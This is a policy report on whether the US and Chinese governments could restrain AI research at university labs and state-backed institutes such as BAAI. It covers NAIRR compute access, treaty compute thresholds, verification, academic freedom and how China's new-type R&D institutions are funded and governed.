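# University labs and state-backed AI research institutes in the United States and China: can governments restrain their research?

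## What these institutions are and what restraining research means

Companies build the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but universities and government-founded, government-funded institutes also do a good deal of AI research. In the United States, university groups with little computing power do most of the research outside companies. China has university groups too, but it also has several state-backed institutes, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory. If either government promised the other to hold back dangerous AI research, it would be responsible for these bodies as well as for its companies.

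Neither government has promised to restrain these institutions' research. In September 2026 the two agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, which on risks commit them only to "exchange views". The talks involve no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced one limit, which applies to armed forces and not to laboratories: no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that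 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), shows what a government might promise if it agreed to restrain research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty's eighth article would require each state to prevent prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction" and forbid the state to assist such research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A public university routinely does all of those things. Some Chinese institutes were founded by city governments and do most of them, so the state would be restraining bodies it had created.

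### The institutions

A university lab is a research group led by academics and employed by a public or private university. Typically, one professor runs it with some doctoral students and a few postdoctoral researchers, chooses its questions, and raises much of its money from outside the university. Few such groups can afford many of the specialised chips used to train AI models. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, leads the programme and runs it with private companies and non-profits.

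A state-backed institute is a research body outside the universities that a central or local government founded and largely funds. Beijing's science commission and its Haidian District launched one such institute, BAAI, in 2018, according to Beijing Daily. Its first dean, Huang Tiejun, was a professor at Peking University, which counts BAAI among Beijing's new research and development institutions. These "new-type R and D institutions" usually start with local government money and have freer rules on hiring, budgets and projects than older state institutes. Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) reports his view of the job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". A state-backed institute need not look like a government department. BAAI calls itself a "private non-profit organization", and its founding members include companies and universities.

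Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, belongs to the same class. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes it in its *Profile* as a state-backed lab with excellent resources. Its head, Zhou Bowen, previously worked at IBM and the retailer JD.com. He favours building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area, but also argues for strong safeguards and more spending on safety research. The laboratory publishes tests of how well language models resist attack and misuse.

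American university groups and these two institutes are different types of institution. China also has ordinary university labs, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Institute of Artificial General Intelligence, which trains students and runs joint laboratories with companies and a hospital. The United States also has national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which the Department of Energy owns and which in some ways resemble BAAI more than any professor's group does. If the Chinese government turns out to have more control over BAAI than the US government has over a lab at Stanford, the difference may come partly from the type of institution and not only from the political system.

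The boundary is also blurred inside China. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed body, works as a single operation with AI research centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities, according to *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. An order that named only the institute might let the same people continue their work under a university's name.

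### Compute, frontier models and open weights

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. To set them, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This process is called training, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

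Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Their proposed treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A university with a modest cluster could therefore easily reach the monitored range but would need years to reach the forbidden one.

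A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Models lose that status quickly, and neither of the two just named would qualify now. Training compute is a rough guide to who can build one, because methods improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that trend held for four years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken about 8 × 10²⁵. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the requirement about sevenfold. Labs that will never train a frontier model matter mainly because a small group can find a method that somebody else then applies with far more chips.

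A model has open weights if its developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight models. Users of a closed model must go through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access.

### Three acts a government might restrain

Restraint here means that a government stops or delays a kind of research, the publication of its results, or the release of what it produced, such as a model's weights.

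An experiment runs on particular machines for days or months. A large one uses a lot of power and many chips, and an official who learns of it in time can have it stopped while it is running. Publication needs only a paper and a website, and it cannot be undone once other researchers have read the idea. A government therefore has to act before publication, and even then it may only delay the idea's spread until someone else thinks of it. A model's weights are a file, and releasing them is as irreversible as publishing a paper. Release also gives people a working product, while a paper's readers get instructions and must still find the computing power to follow them.

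Whether the experiment, the paper or the release of weights matters most depends on the research. The draft treaty would restrict research on methods for training one model across many small, scattered groups of chips. An experiment with such a method might be small and the resulting model harmless, but the danger is that the paper would show others how to train outside any monitored facility. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, releasing the weights is the greater worry, and a paper about the model might do little harm.

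Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction for American law in *Governing AI R&D*. They discuss a licensing scheme, which would require developers to get approval to train or release a model, separately from classifying research findings as secret, and they expect courts to treat the two differently. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the issues that talks between the two countries still need to address.

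### The means, and what to ask of each

Law is the most obvious means of restraint. A statute or order forbids the act, and a court or agency punishes violations. A government can also refuse grants for a line of work or attach conditions to them. Where it controls access to computing, it can decide who gets time on public machines or who may buy chips. It can also appoint or remove the people who run an institution. Scientists may hold back without any order. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for work with recombinant DNA that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues suggest that a state begin with publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to stay employed and within the law.

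For each of these means, it helps to ask who gives the order, who must obey it, what happens to those who refuse, and who isn't covered. Suppose a US agency adds a condition to its grants that forbids a certain kind of training experiment. Universities that accept the money must obey. A professor who refuses loses the grant, and perhaps the students it paid, but commits no crime. The condition doesn't cover a colleague whose money comes from a company or a foundation. Now suppose the order reaches a Chinese institute through its party committee, the Communist Party body inside the institution, which has a say in appointments and main decisions. The director must obey or risk losing the post. A researcher who leaves for a company, or for a university abroad, may be beyond the committee's reach, though not necessarily the state's.

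### Power, will and proof

A government may be able to restrain a lab but not want to. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that both American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be backing away from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind the other country. The attitude persists. Alongside his November announcement, Bessent argued that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

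A government's willingness to restrain research also depends on evidence that its rival is doing the same. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state that holds back alone may give its rival an advantage. Gathering this evidence is usually called verification, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) define in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

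A government that restrained its university labs might still have little evidence to show a suspicious rival. Most work on verification focuses on companies. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work, and much university research falls below that threshold. The draft treaty covers any cluster of more than sixteen H100s or the equivalent, but Scher and colleagues say clusters of under a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find. Evidence about a small lab would have to come mainly from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. There are also many more people to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences,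 where academics and company researchers mix.

### Academic freedom

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose, conduct, publish and discuss research without political interference. It might prevent a government from restraining research, or it might supply the warnings and openness that restraint depends on. Both could be true of the same country, because the first mostly concerns the government's power to restrain research, while the second mostly concerns its will to do so and proof that it has.

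Academic freedom could block a government from restraining research. Scholars who choose their own questions have no superior who can tell them to drop one, and US courts may well back them. Mark and Scher find broad precedent that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protects academic freedom, and conclude that it will protect AI research in an academic setting. An order to keep such research secret would be a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before publication, and US courts presume those unconstitutional. If this is right, the government whose scholars are less free can promise more restraint. The argument is much weaker against quieter means, such as withholding grants or supercomputer time, because the right to choose a topic does not include a right to either.

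On the other hypothesis, a government that silences its scientists loses the people most likely to notice a danger and report it. It also loses a way of reassuring others. Foreign experts can read what an open lab publishes and talk to its staff, and researchers are better witnesses when they don't fear punishment. Baker and colleagues say a verification scheme has to find a way to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state. But openness adds to the danger when the publication is itself the hazard, because freedom to publish protects dangerous papers as well as warnings about them.

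Scientists have sometimes used that freedom to keep results secret. Mark and Scher write that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, chose to withhold papers before the US government imposed secrecy on atomic research. One of those papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists, whose similar measurements were wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Withholding papers could conceal only so much, though, because the basic science behind the bomb had been in print for years.

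## Computing power for American university researchers

An American university group can get computing power from its own machines, its campus, its state, the federal government or a company. Federal agencies can refuse access to some of these, including several of the larger machines that academics use. A researcher they turn away can often find another machine, but usually a smaller one.

### Where the chips come from

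In the smallest setups, a research group buys a single machine and keeps it in the department. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training models on university hardware, cites a professor at an American liberal arts college who said the college had no cluster, only one desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, chips made mainly for video games.

Many universities also run a shared cluster. A typical one has a few hundred data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop. Researchers receive credits or hours of computing time, submit jobs to scheduling software and often wait a long time. They commonly try a method on their group's own machine before scaling it up on the cluster. Each university decides who can use its cluster. Brigham Young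 University, a private university in Utah, lets eligible staff and students use its machines for free and revokes the accounts of those who break its rules, under its Office of Research Computing's *Acceptable Usage Policy*.

Some states now pay for larger machines. In *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026) describe a $50 million machine in Utah with 264 Nvidia H200 chips, which they expected to be fully running by autumn 2026. The partners are the state, the University of Utah, a family foundation, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, and the university's computing centre runs the machine. The university's researchers can also use, as guests, about 400 older and newer chips that individual groups bought. Universities also share equipment across state lines. The National Research Platform, which NSF supports, links chips on many campuses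 and manages them for colleges that lack the staff, according to NJEdge (2026), a New Jersey education network.

NSF itself pays for supercomputers that universities operate and that academics anywhere in the country can apply to use. The figures that Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) give in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* add up to 1,360 chips of the H100 class, spread over five machines. The largest, Vista in Texas, has 608. Researchers can also reach many NSF-funded machines through ACCESS, a programme that gives newcomers small amounts of time quickly and makes larger requests compete. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027, as Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

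Companies are the remaining source of computing power. Cloud companies rent out chips powerful enough for leading-edge research, but usually at prices academics cannot afford, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025). Interns and collaborators can sometimes use the internal clusters of Google, Meta or Nvidia, which range from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. They cannot always publish what they find there, the NSF workshop noted. Companies also sell access to closed models, but researchers cannot do many kinds of experiments without the weights. Some companies give away chips or credits, mostly through the NAIRR.

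### What surveys show about access

The survey that people usually cite, *$100K or 100 Days*, is now dated. For three weeks in April 2024, it asked academics who work on AI what computing they could use for their experiments. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most relied on machines at their own institution, very few used the cloud, and 85% had no budget for it, a figure that Allen and Taufer repeat. The survey recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the sample may not represent the field well. People who struggle to get chips might also have been more eager to answer.

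More recent evidence mostly covers money and use rather than chips per person. Allen and Taufer draw on the 2025 Taulbee Survey of computing departments that award doctorates, using a cohort of 57 American units. In the latest year, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th percentile or below. They also found that researchers at R1 universities, the category with the highest research activity, made up about 71% of users of the shared national machines between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

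Allen and Taufer regard this concentration as a fairness problem. It would help a government trying to restrain research, because most of the heavy use of those machines takes place at perhaps 150 or 200 universities, so officials would have fewer places to watch.

It is less clear how much computing power determines a paper's influence. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers with more computing tended to have more citations, but it found no strong correlation between computing and whether the work came from a university or a company. A later study of papers at leading language-research conferences concluded, as its title states, that *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). The two results are compatible because many influential papers can still come from work on few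 chips, even if papers with more computing tend to be cited more. If many do, a government could not reliably limit influential ideas by limiting chips.

### The NAIRR, from plan to operations centre

In January 2023, the federal task force that planned the NAIRR proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress has provided nothing close to that. Instead, NSF started the 2024 pilot under an executive order by President Biden, using existing federal machines and whatever companies would contribute. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked that order, an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop. It was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it going.

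When NSF invited bids for an operations centre, the pilot had connected just over 400 research teams with resources from 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits. By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) reports the San Diego Supercomputer Center's figure of about 900, but that includes educators.

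That month NSF awarded $35 million over five years for the operations centre. The San Diego centre, part of the University of California, leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single national portal, help users, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. The award comes to $7 million a year, while the task force's plan called for more than $430 million a year. The real gap is smaller, because the plan included computing itself and NSF pays for its supercomputers separately. The award mainly pays for coordination and support, so the number of chips depends on other budgets.

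Those budgets are under pressure. For the 2026 fiscal year, the House Appropriations Committee's bill proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). For 2027, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes support for moving the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but would cut NSF's total AI funding from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. The agency also requests $81 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a project led from Texas that should give NAIRR users access to larger-scale computing.

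Congress is unlikely to cut NSF's budget as deeply as the president wants. The agency has $8.75 billion for 2026. The administration asked for $3.96 billion for 2027, and in May the House committee approved $7 billion, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. The committee also told NSF to give priority to AI, so the NAIRR may do better than the rest of the agency.

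The NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. Members of Congress first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would provide one, in July 2023. The current House version has passed the full science committee, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Two senators from each party reintroduced the Senate version on 29 April 2026. AIP's bill tracker, *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists no action since. The House version would fund the NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry, with no new appropriation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. A separate draft AI bill would let the programme accept cash, services and property from companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*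 (2026).

The administration has tied the NAIRR to its Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the operations centre is specifically aligned with the mission because it gives researchers outside the government access to computing and data. The Department of Energy offered $293 million for Genesis research in March 2026 and gave applicants about six weeks to apply for the first phase. The 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the department's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, even though it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion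 to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to expand access to computing. Every federal decision about academic computing since 2024 that bears on the NAIRR has aimed to widen or speed up the use of AI. The budget cuts would reduce what researchers can do, but nobody has proposed them as a way to hold back dangerous work.

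### How a researcher gets time on the NAIRR

To get computing through the NAIRR, everyone on a project must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the machines are open to non-citizens. The NAIRR doesn't provide money for the research itself, so applicants are expected to have funding already, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The application is at most three pages long, and the professor can send it at any time. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), who train applicants, explain in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* what it has to contain: the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing needed, any support or restrictions on data and code, and a list of the whole team, including students. About once a month, at least two expert reviewers read each proposal. They judge it on six criteria:

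- fit with the programme's focus areas
- readiness, and the prospect of progress soon
- technical feasibility
- need for the NAIRR's resources
- the team's relevant experience
- the estimate of the computing required

Proposals that pass go to a matching committee, which decides what machine each project will use and may grant less than the applicant requested or offer a different machine. Every organisation that supplies resources, including the companies, has a representative on the committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the outside partners. Applicants should hear within three months and then need one to three weeks to get set up. Small trials of up to three months have a quicker route, with an answer in two weeks, and a "deep partnership" route is available to those who want to work closely with a particular company.

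A successful applicant has twelve months to use the computing time, up from six in the pilot's first call. The professor must report on progress and make the results openly available. The programme publishes the professor's name, the project's title and abstract, and the resources granted. Each machine may have further rules. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, users must keep their identity and affiliation up to date and verifiable, and ACCESS reports illegal activity to the authorities.

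### How much training an allocation allows

The programme sets no upper limit on requests. Michael and Middelkoop show applicants a sample request that they rate as excellent. It asks for 50,000 hours on A100 chips, the generation before the H100, plus time on a different kind of processor. An A100 can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format usually used for training. At 40% of that peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, 50,000 hours yield about 2 × 10²² operations.

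If all of that went into one model, the run would just enter the range from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor. But the sample divides its time among some 200 training runs. The applicants report that one earlier run took about 500 hours on an A100, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftieth of the treaty's lower threshold. Much ordinary academic training probably also consists of many small runs that a rule based on training compute would not cover.

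A larger allocation of 100 H100s for 30 days could provide about 260 million seconds of chip time. At 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that makes about 10²³ operations. This is well inside the monitored range and a thousandth of 10²⁶, the threshold that American rules for the largest models have used.

The same assumptions give the time each of these machines would need if it did nothing else:

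| Machine | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100s in a department | 72 days | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 3 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| Utah's state machine (264 H200s) | 1 day | 4 months | 30 years |
| Vista in Texas (608 chips) | 11 hours | 7 weeks | 13 years |
| All 1,360 H100-class chips on the NAIRR's list | 5 hours | 3 weeks | 6 years |

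These times are approximate. Scher and colleagues' estimate for sixteen H100s implies about two and a half times as much useful work from each chip as the table does, partly because training software can use less precise numbers. The last row is also unrealistic, since the chips are in five different places and thousands of people want to use them. The four-chip row is generous too, because many departments have older chips than these.

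Still, the table gives a fair idea of where federal control over computing would matter. To exceed 10²⁴ operations, a university group would need most of a large shared machine for weeks or months, and the machine's operators would certainly notice. To exceed 10²², it might need only a few good chips and enough time. A government could probably hold academics below the treaty's upper threshold by dealing with a modest number of machine operators, but to enforce the lower threshold it would have to oversee computing in individual departments.

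### Refusing access as a means of restraint

NSF could probably tell NAIRR reviewers to turn down a class of research. Reviewers already consider whether a project fits the programme's focus areas, which the programme updated in 2025. Dropping a topic from that list would not be enough, because reviewers may still consider projects outside the focus areas as a lower priority. NSF would need an explicit exclusion, or a seventh criterion on whether the results could do serious harm. No statute yet makes the programme permanent, so NSF could presumably add either without waiting for Congress.

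The programme does not seem to have refused any project on grounds of danger, though a refusal might not be on the public record, because the programme publishes only a list of the projects it accepted. None of the six criteria concerns danger. The common failings that Michael and Middelkoop list are poor formatting, weak evidence of merit or feasibility, and resource estimates that don't add up. One of their sample proposals asks for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, and they object that its arithmetic does not lead to that total.

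The present terms also favour release. One focus area is the creation of open-source AI tools and models, and every project must share its results. A group that wanted to withhold a hazardous finding would be at odds with the terms of its allocation. To restrain research, NSF would have to write an exception to the sharing requirement as well as a ground for refusal.

Reviewers would then have to recognise the forbidden work from a three-page proposal. That would be fairly easy if the proposal was to train one very large model, but much harder if it was for a new training method, which could pass for routine work on efficiency. While a job runs, the scheduling software records who is using how many chips and for how long, but these records reveal little about its purpose. Applicants who lied would risk their future access and perhaps their careers, so most would probably comply. But a vague,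 truthful description might still be approved.

Giving everyone less computing power would avoid the need to identify dangerous projects, but it would restrict useful research just as much. NAIRR allocations at the University of Utah, for example, include one for detecting misalignment in language models, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend, and one for diagnosing blood disorders.

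The companies that donate resources also have some power. Through the matching committee, they see proposals, except those that applicants have asked to hide from them, and help decide where projects go. The published procedure gives them no veto over a project that uses only government machines. They hardly need a veto over the use of their own machines and models, because they can stop offering them. In September 2025 and again in January 2026, the programme listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". It gave no reason, and the donated time may have run out, but applicants could not use those services either way. Anthropic and OpenAI supply access to their models, and could presumably refuse uses that break their terms of service. If Congress adopts the House plan to run the NAIRR on donations, the programme will depend more on companies, which may want researchers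 to avoid some topics for reasons unrelated to safety.

A researcher whom the NAIRR refused could seek computing power elsewhere. ACCESS is the weakest alternative, since NSF funds it too and could apply the same exclusion. A campus cluster is better, particularly at a private university that bought the machine with its own money. A state machine such as Utah's has enough chips to perform 10²³ operations in eleven days, and its partners include no federal agency. NSF's new regional hubs could add more such machines, though the terms of the awards would determine whether a federal exclusion applied to them. A well-funded group could also rent chips, or a student could pursue the idea during an internship at a company with far more chips.

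Refusing computing time would therefore work best against large experiments by groups without rich universities or industry contacts, which are the groups the NAIRR exists to help. It would delay other groups by some months and do little to restrain work that fits on four chips. It would not prevent publication, except of papers that need a large experiment to be convincing.

The NAIRR publishes each accepted project's leader, abstract and resources, which could help the US government prove its restraint to a rival. A Chinese official could check the list for forbidden topics or suspiciously large grants of computing time. The check would not detect misleading abstracts or cover any work done on campus, state and company computers.

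## How Chinese state-backed institutes are founded, funded and run

The government that founds a Chinese state-backed institute may also pay for its chips, so a few officials can decide whether a large experiment goes ahead. An American professor turned down by one funder can usually try another. Chinese officials nevertheless gave the institutes looser rules than older state laboratories had, because those laboratories had long struggled to turn discoveries into products.

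### What makes an institution "new-type"

China built its older research system after 1949, mostly on the Soviet model. Officials allocated resources by administrative order, and state institutes, universities, industrial ministries and the military had little involvement in one another's research, according to Hu's lecture *Science and Technology Entrepreneurship and the Building of New-Type R&D Institutions* (2020). The government has been trying to loosen this system since 1985.

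Many early new-type institutions appeared in Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen. In 1999 Guangdong reclassified its 69 provincial institutes, stopped covering all their costs and pushed them towards the market, but many adapted badly. A deputy head of the province's science department told Science and Technology Daily (2018) that the gap these institutes left was the main reason the new institutions grew so fast. Guangdong had 219 of the new institutions by the end of 2017. The newspaper described them as having no administrative rank, no funding and no quota of state posts, so they had to earn their own income. The AI institutes that came later did receive funding, but they were also free of administrative rank and quotas of state posts.

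National guidance followed in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019). The ministry defined these institutions as independent legal bodies that mainly do research, develop technology or provide research services. They can take any of three legal forms:

- a public institution, the usual form of Chinese universities and older institutes, which a government department creates and leads
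- a company
- a "private non-enterprise unit", a type of non-profit that may not pay dividends to its funders

A city, a district, a company or several such bodies together can found a new-type research institution. The ministry holds that whoever sets up an institution is responsible for it and can dissolve it. The board includes the funders, outside experts and the institution's own representatives. It chooses the head and approves annual plans, budgets and pay. The head runs the research and answers to the board. In older state institutes, the head usually works under the leadership of the Party committee, as Xu, Ding and Liu (2025) explain in *Drawing on Corporate Management to Improve the Governance of Chinese Research Institutes*. The ministry wants Party organisations in new-type institutions too.

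The new institutions differ most clearly from the old in hiring. An ordinary public institution has a rank in the state hierarchy, a quota of posts and a ceiling on its total wage bill. Shanghai exempts new-type public institutions from all three under the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *Measures for the Registration and Performance Evaluation of New-Type R&D Institutions* (2025). A director hiring an engineer from a company, at a company salary, therefore doesn't have to wait for a vacant post or hold down other staff's pay. The ministry also favours open recruitment and pay that depends on results, and it lets institutions give researchers shares in what they invent. University staff may work at an institution part-time under contract.

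The institutions are also supposed to be free to choose their own topics, open and close research units, and move people and equipment between them. But the ministry's document is guidance, often worded with "should" and "in principle", so an institution's actual freedom depends a good deal on its city.

### How the money is granted

Shanghai plans some institutions to carry out strategic tasks for the city or the country. *Shanghai Explores Negative-List Management of Research Funds* (Ge, 2023) describes how the city funds them under a policy it announced that year. If the government at the relevant level approves, an institution can receive its budget under a contract that fixes its tasks and total funding. It may spend the money on anything that is not on a list of forbidden uses. Officials evaluate the results over several years, and their evaluation influences whether the institution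 continues, how much money it gets and how they rate its head.

Institutions founded by companies or other private parties compete for much smaller sums. Under the rules that took effect in January 2026, such an institution needs at least 20 researchers, ten of them full-time, and equipment that cost at least 1 million yuan. It must also spend a minimum amount, or a minimum share of its income, on research. Outside evaluators grade applicants each year. At most a tenth can get an A, which is worth up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. A B is worth up to 2 million yuan and a C up to 1 million. The rest, normally more than half, get nothing. The city and the district split the cost, and no subsidy may exceed a fifth of what the institution spent on research the year before.

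At American prices in mid-2025, the largest of these subsidies would have bought just over twenty H100 chips. That might support a good research group, but training a very large model would require a contract budget, a special grant or investors.

Beijing has ten new-type R&D institutions, in fields including AI, quantum technology and brain science, according to Qianlong.com's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). The city gives them stable, long-term funding and judges them by milestones. Researchers at the science ministry's evaluation centre studied eight of Beijing's institutions in *Experience and Enlightenment from the Construction of New R&D Institutions*. They thought the city had done well at planning the institutions and concentrating resources in them, but found weaknesses in their long-term sustainability, collaboration with others and ability to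 attract talent.

A founder that pays in this way gives up control over individual purchases and appointments but keeps a large say over the institution's purpose. A Shanghai official who wanted less of some kind of research could leave it out of the next contract. That might not stop the work, because the institution could pursue it under a broadly worded task or with money earned elsewhere.

### How BAAI can be both private and state-backed

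Beijing's city government and Haidian District launched BAAI in 2018 with backing from the national science ministry, according to *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* (Jiang, 2024). BAAI nevertheless describes itself as private.

The two descriptions are compatible because "private" here refers to the unit's legal form, not its funding. The Chinese word in "private non-enterprise unit", *minban*, literally means "run by the people" and distinguishes the unit from a public institution, which is part of the state system. A note to the English translation of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's guidance defines such units as non-profits without government funding, but in the guidance itself, the ministry invites local governments to pay for new-type institutions' buildings, equipment and running costs, whatever their legal form. A city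 can therefore found a non-profit and pay most of its costs without making it a public institution, which fits BAAI's description of itself.

Stanford University is also a private non-profit that receives a lot of government money, but no government department founded it or can close it. Under the ministry's principle, the bodies that set up BAAI could dissolve it. Another Beijing institution, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), openly names the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as its supervisor.

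BAAI also has reasons to stress that it is private. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The department alleged that the bodies it was adding had sought American items to support China's military modernisation. BAAI replied that it was a private non-profit research institution and that the decision had no factual basis, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). BAAI also uses this label when it introduces itself to software developers, so it didn't invent it for the dispute, but the label is better evidence of how BAAI is organised than of how independent it is.

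BAAI relies heavily on people who have jobs elsewhere. Beijing Daily reported that three years after its launch it had more than 260 researchers and engineers, over 160 of them full-time and 94 of them part-time "BAAI scholars". By then it had helped to publish more than 1,470 papers. That is a very high number for an institute of its size, which suggests that many came from scholars working in their own university groups. It aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years and to make Beijing a leading centre of AI by 2028.

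BAAI's leaders had other posts too. Huang Tiejun, the first dean, was vice-dean of an AI institute at Peking University, according to Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) in *China's Advanced AI Research*. Xu Bo, who also had a leading role at BAAI, directed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a state institute founded in 1956. Zhang Hongjiang, a former technology chief of Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, was on BAAI's board. Huang now chairs BAAI, and Wang Zhongyuan was its head by June 2024.

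This makes BAAI partly an institute and partly a way to bring together people employed by other institutions. *The Operational Logic of Internal Governance in New Types of R&D Institutions* (Han, Li and Chen, 2026) treats this as a common difficulty. New-type institutions tend to involve many parties and have blurred boundaries and changing goals, so the usual management models don't describe them well. A government that wanted to know who was doing a certain kind of research at BAAI would need to check a list of collaborators as well as the payroll.

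### WuDao

WuDao, a series of language models, was BAAI's largest early project and is the best-documented case of how a Chinese city can turn an institute's idea into a large experiment. Beijing Daily's *Why Has Beijing Become a Source of AI Innovation?* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing largely on Huang's recollections.

The project began in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as a "hundred-person large model plan". More than 100 researchers from ten universities, research institutes, companies and other bodies set out to train very large models that could handle Chinese and English, and images as well as text. They decided from the start to share the results openly, while researchers were still debating whether to do that with large AI models.

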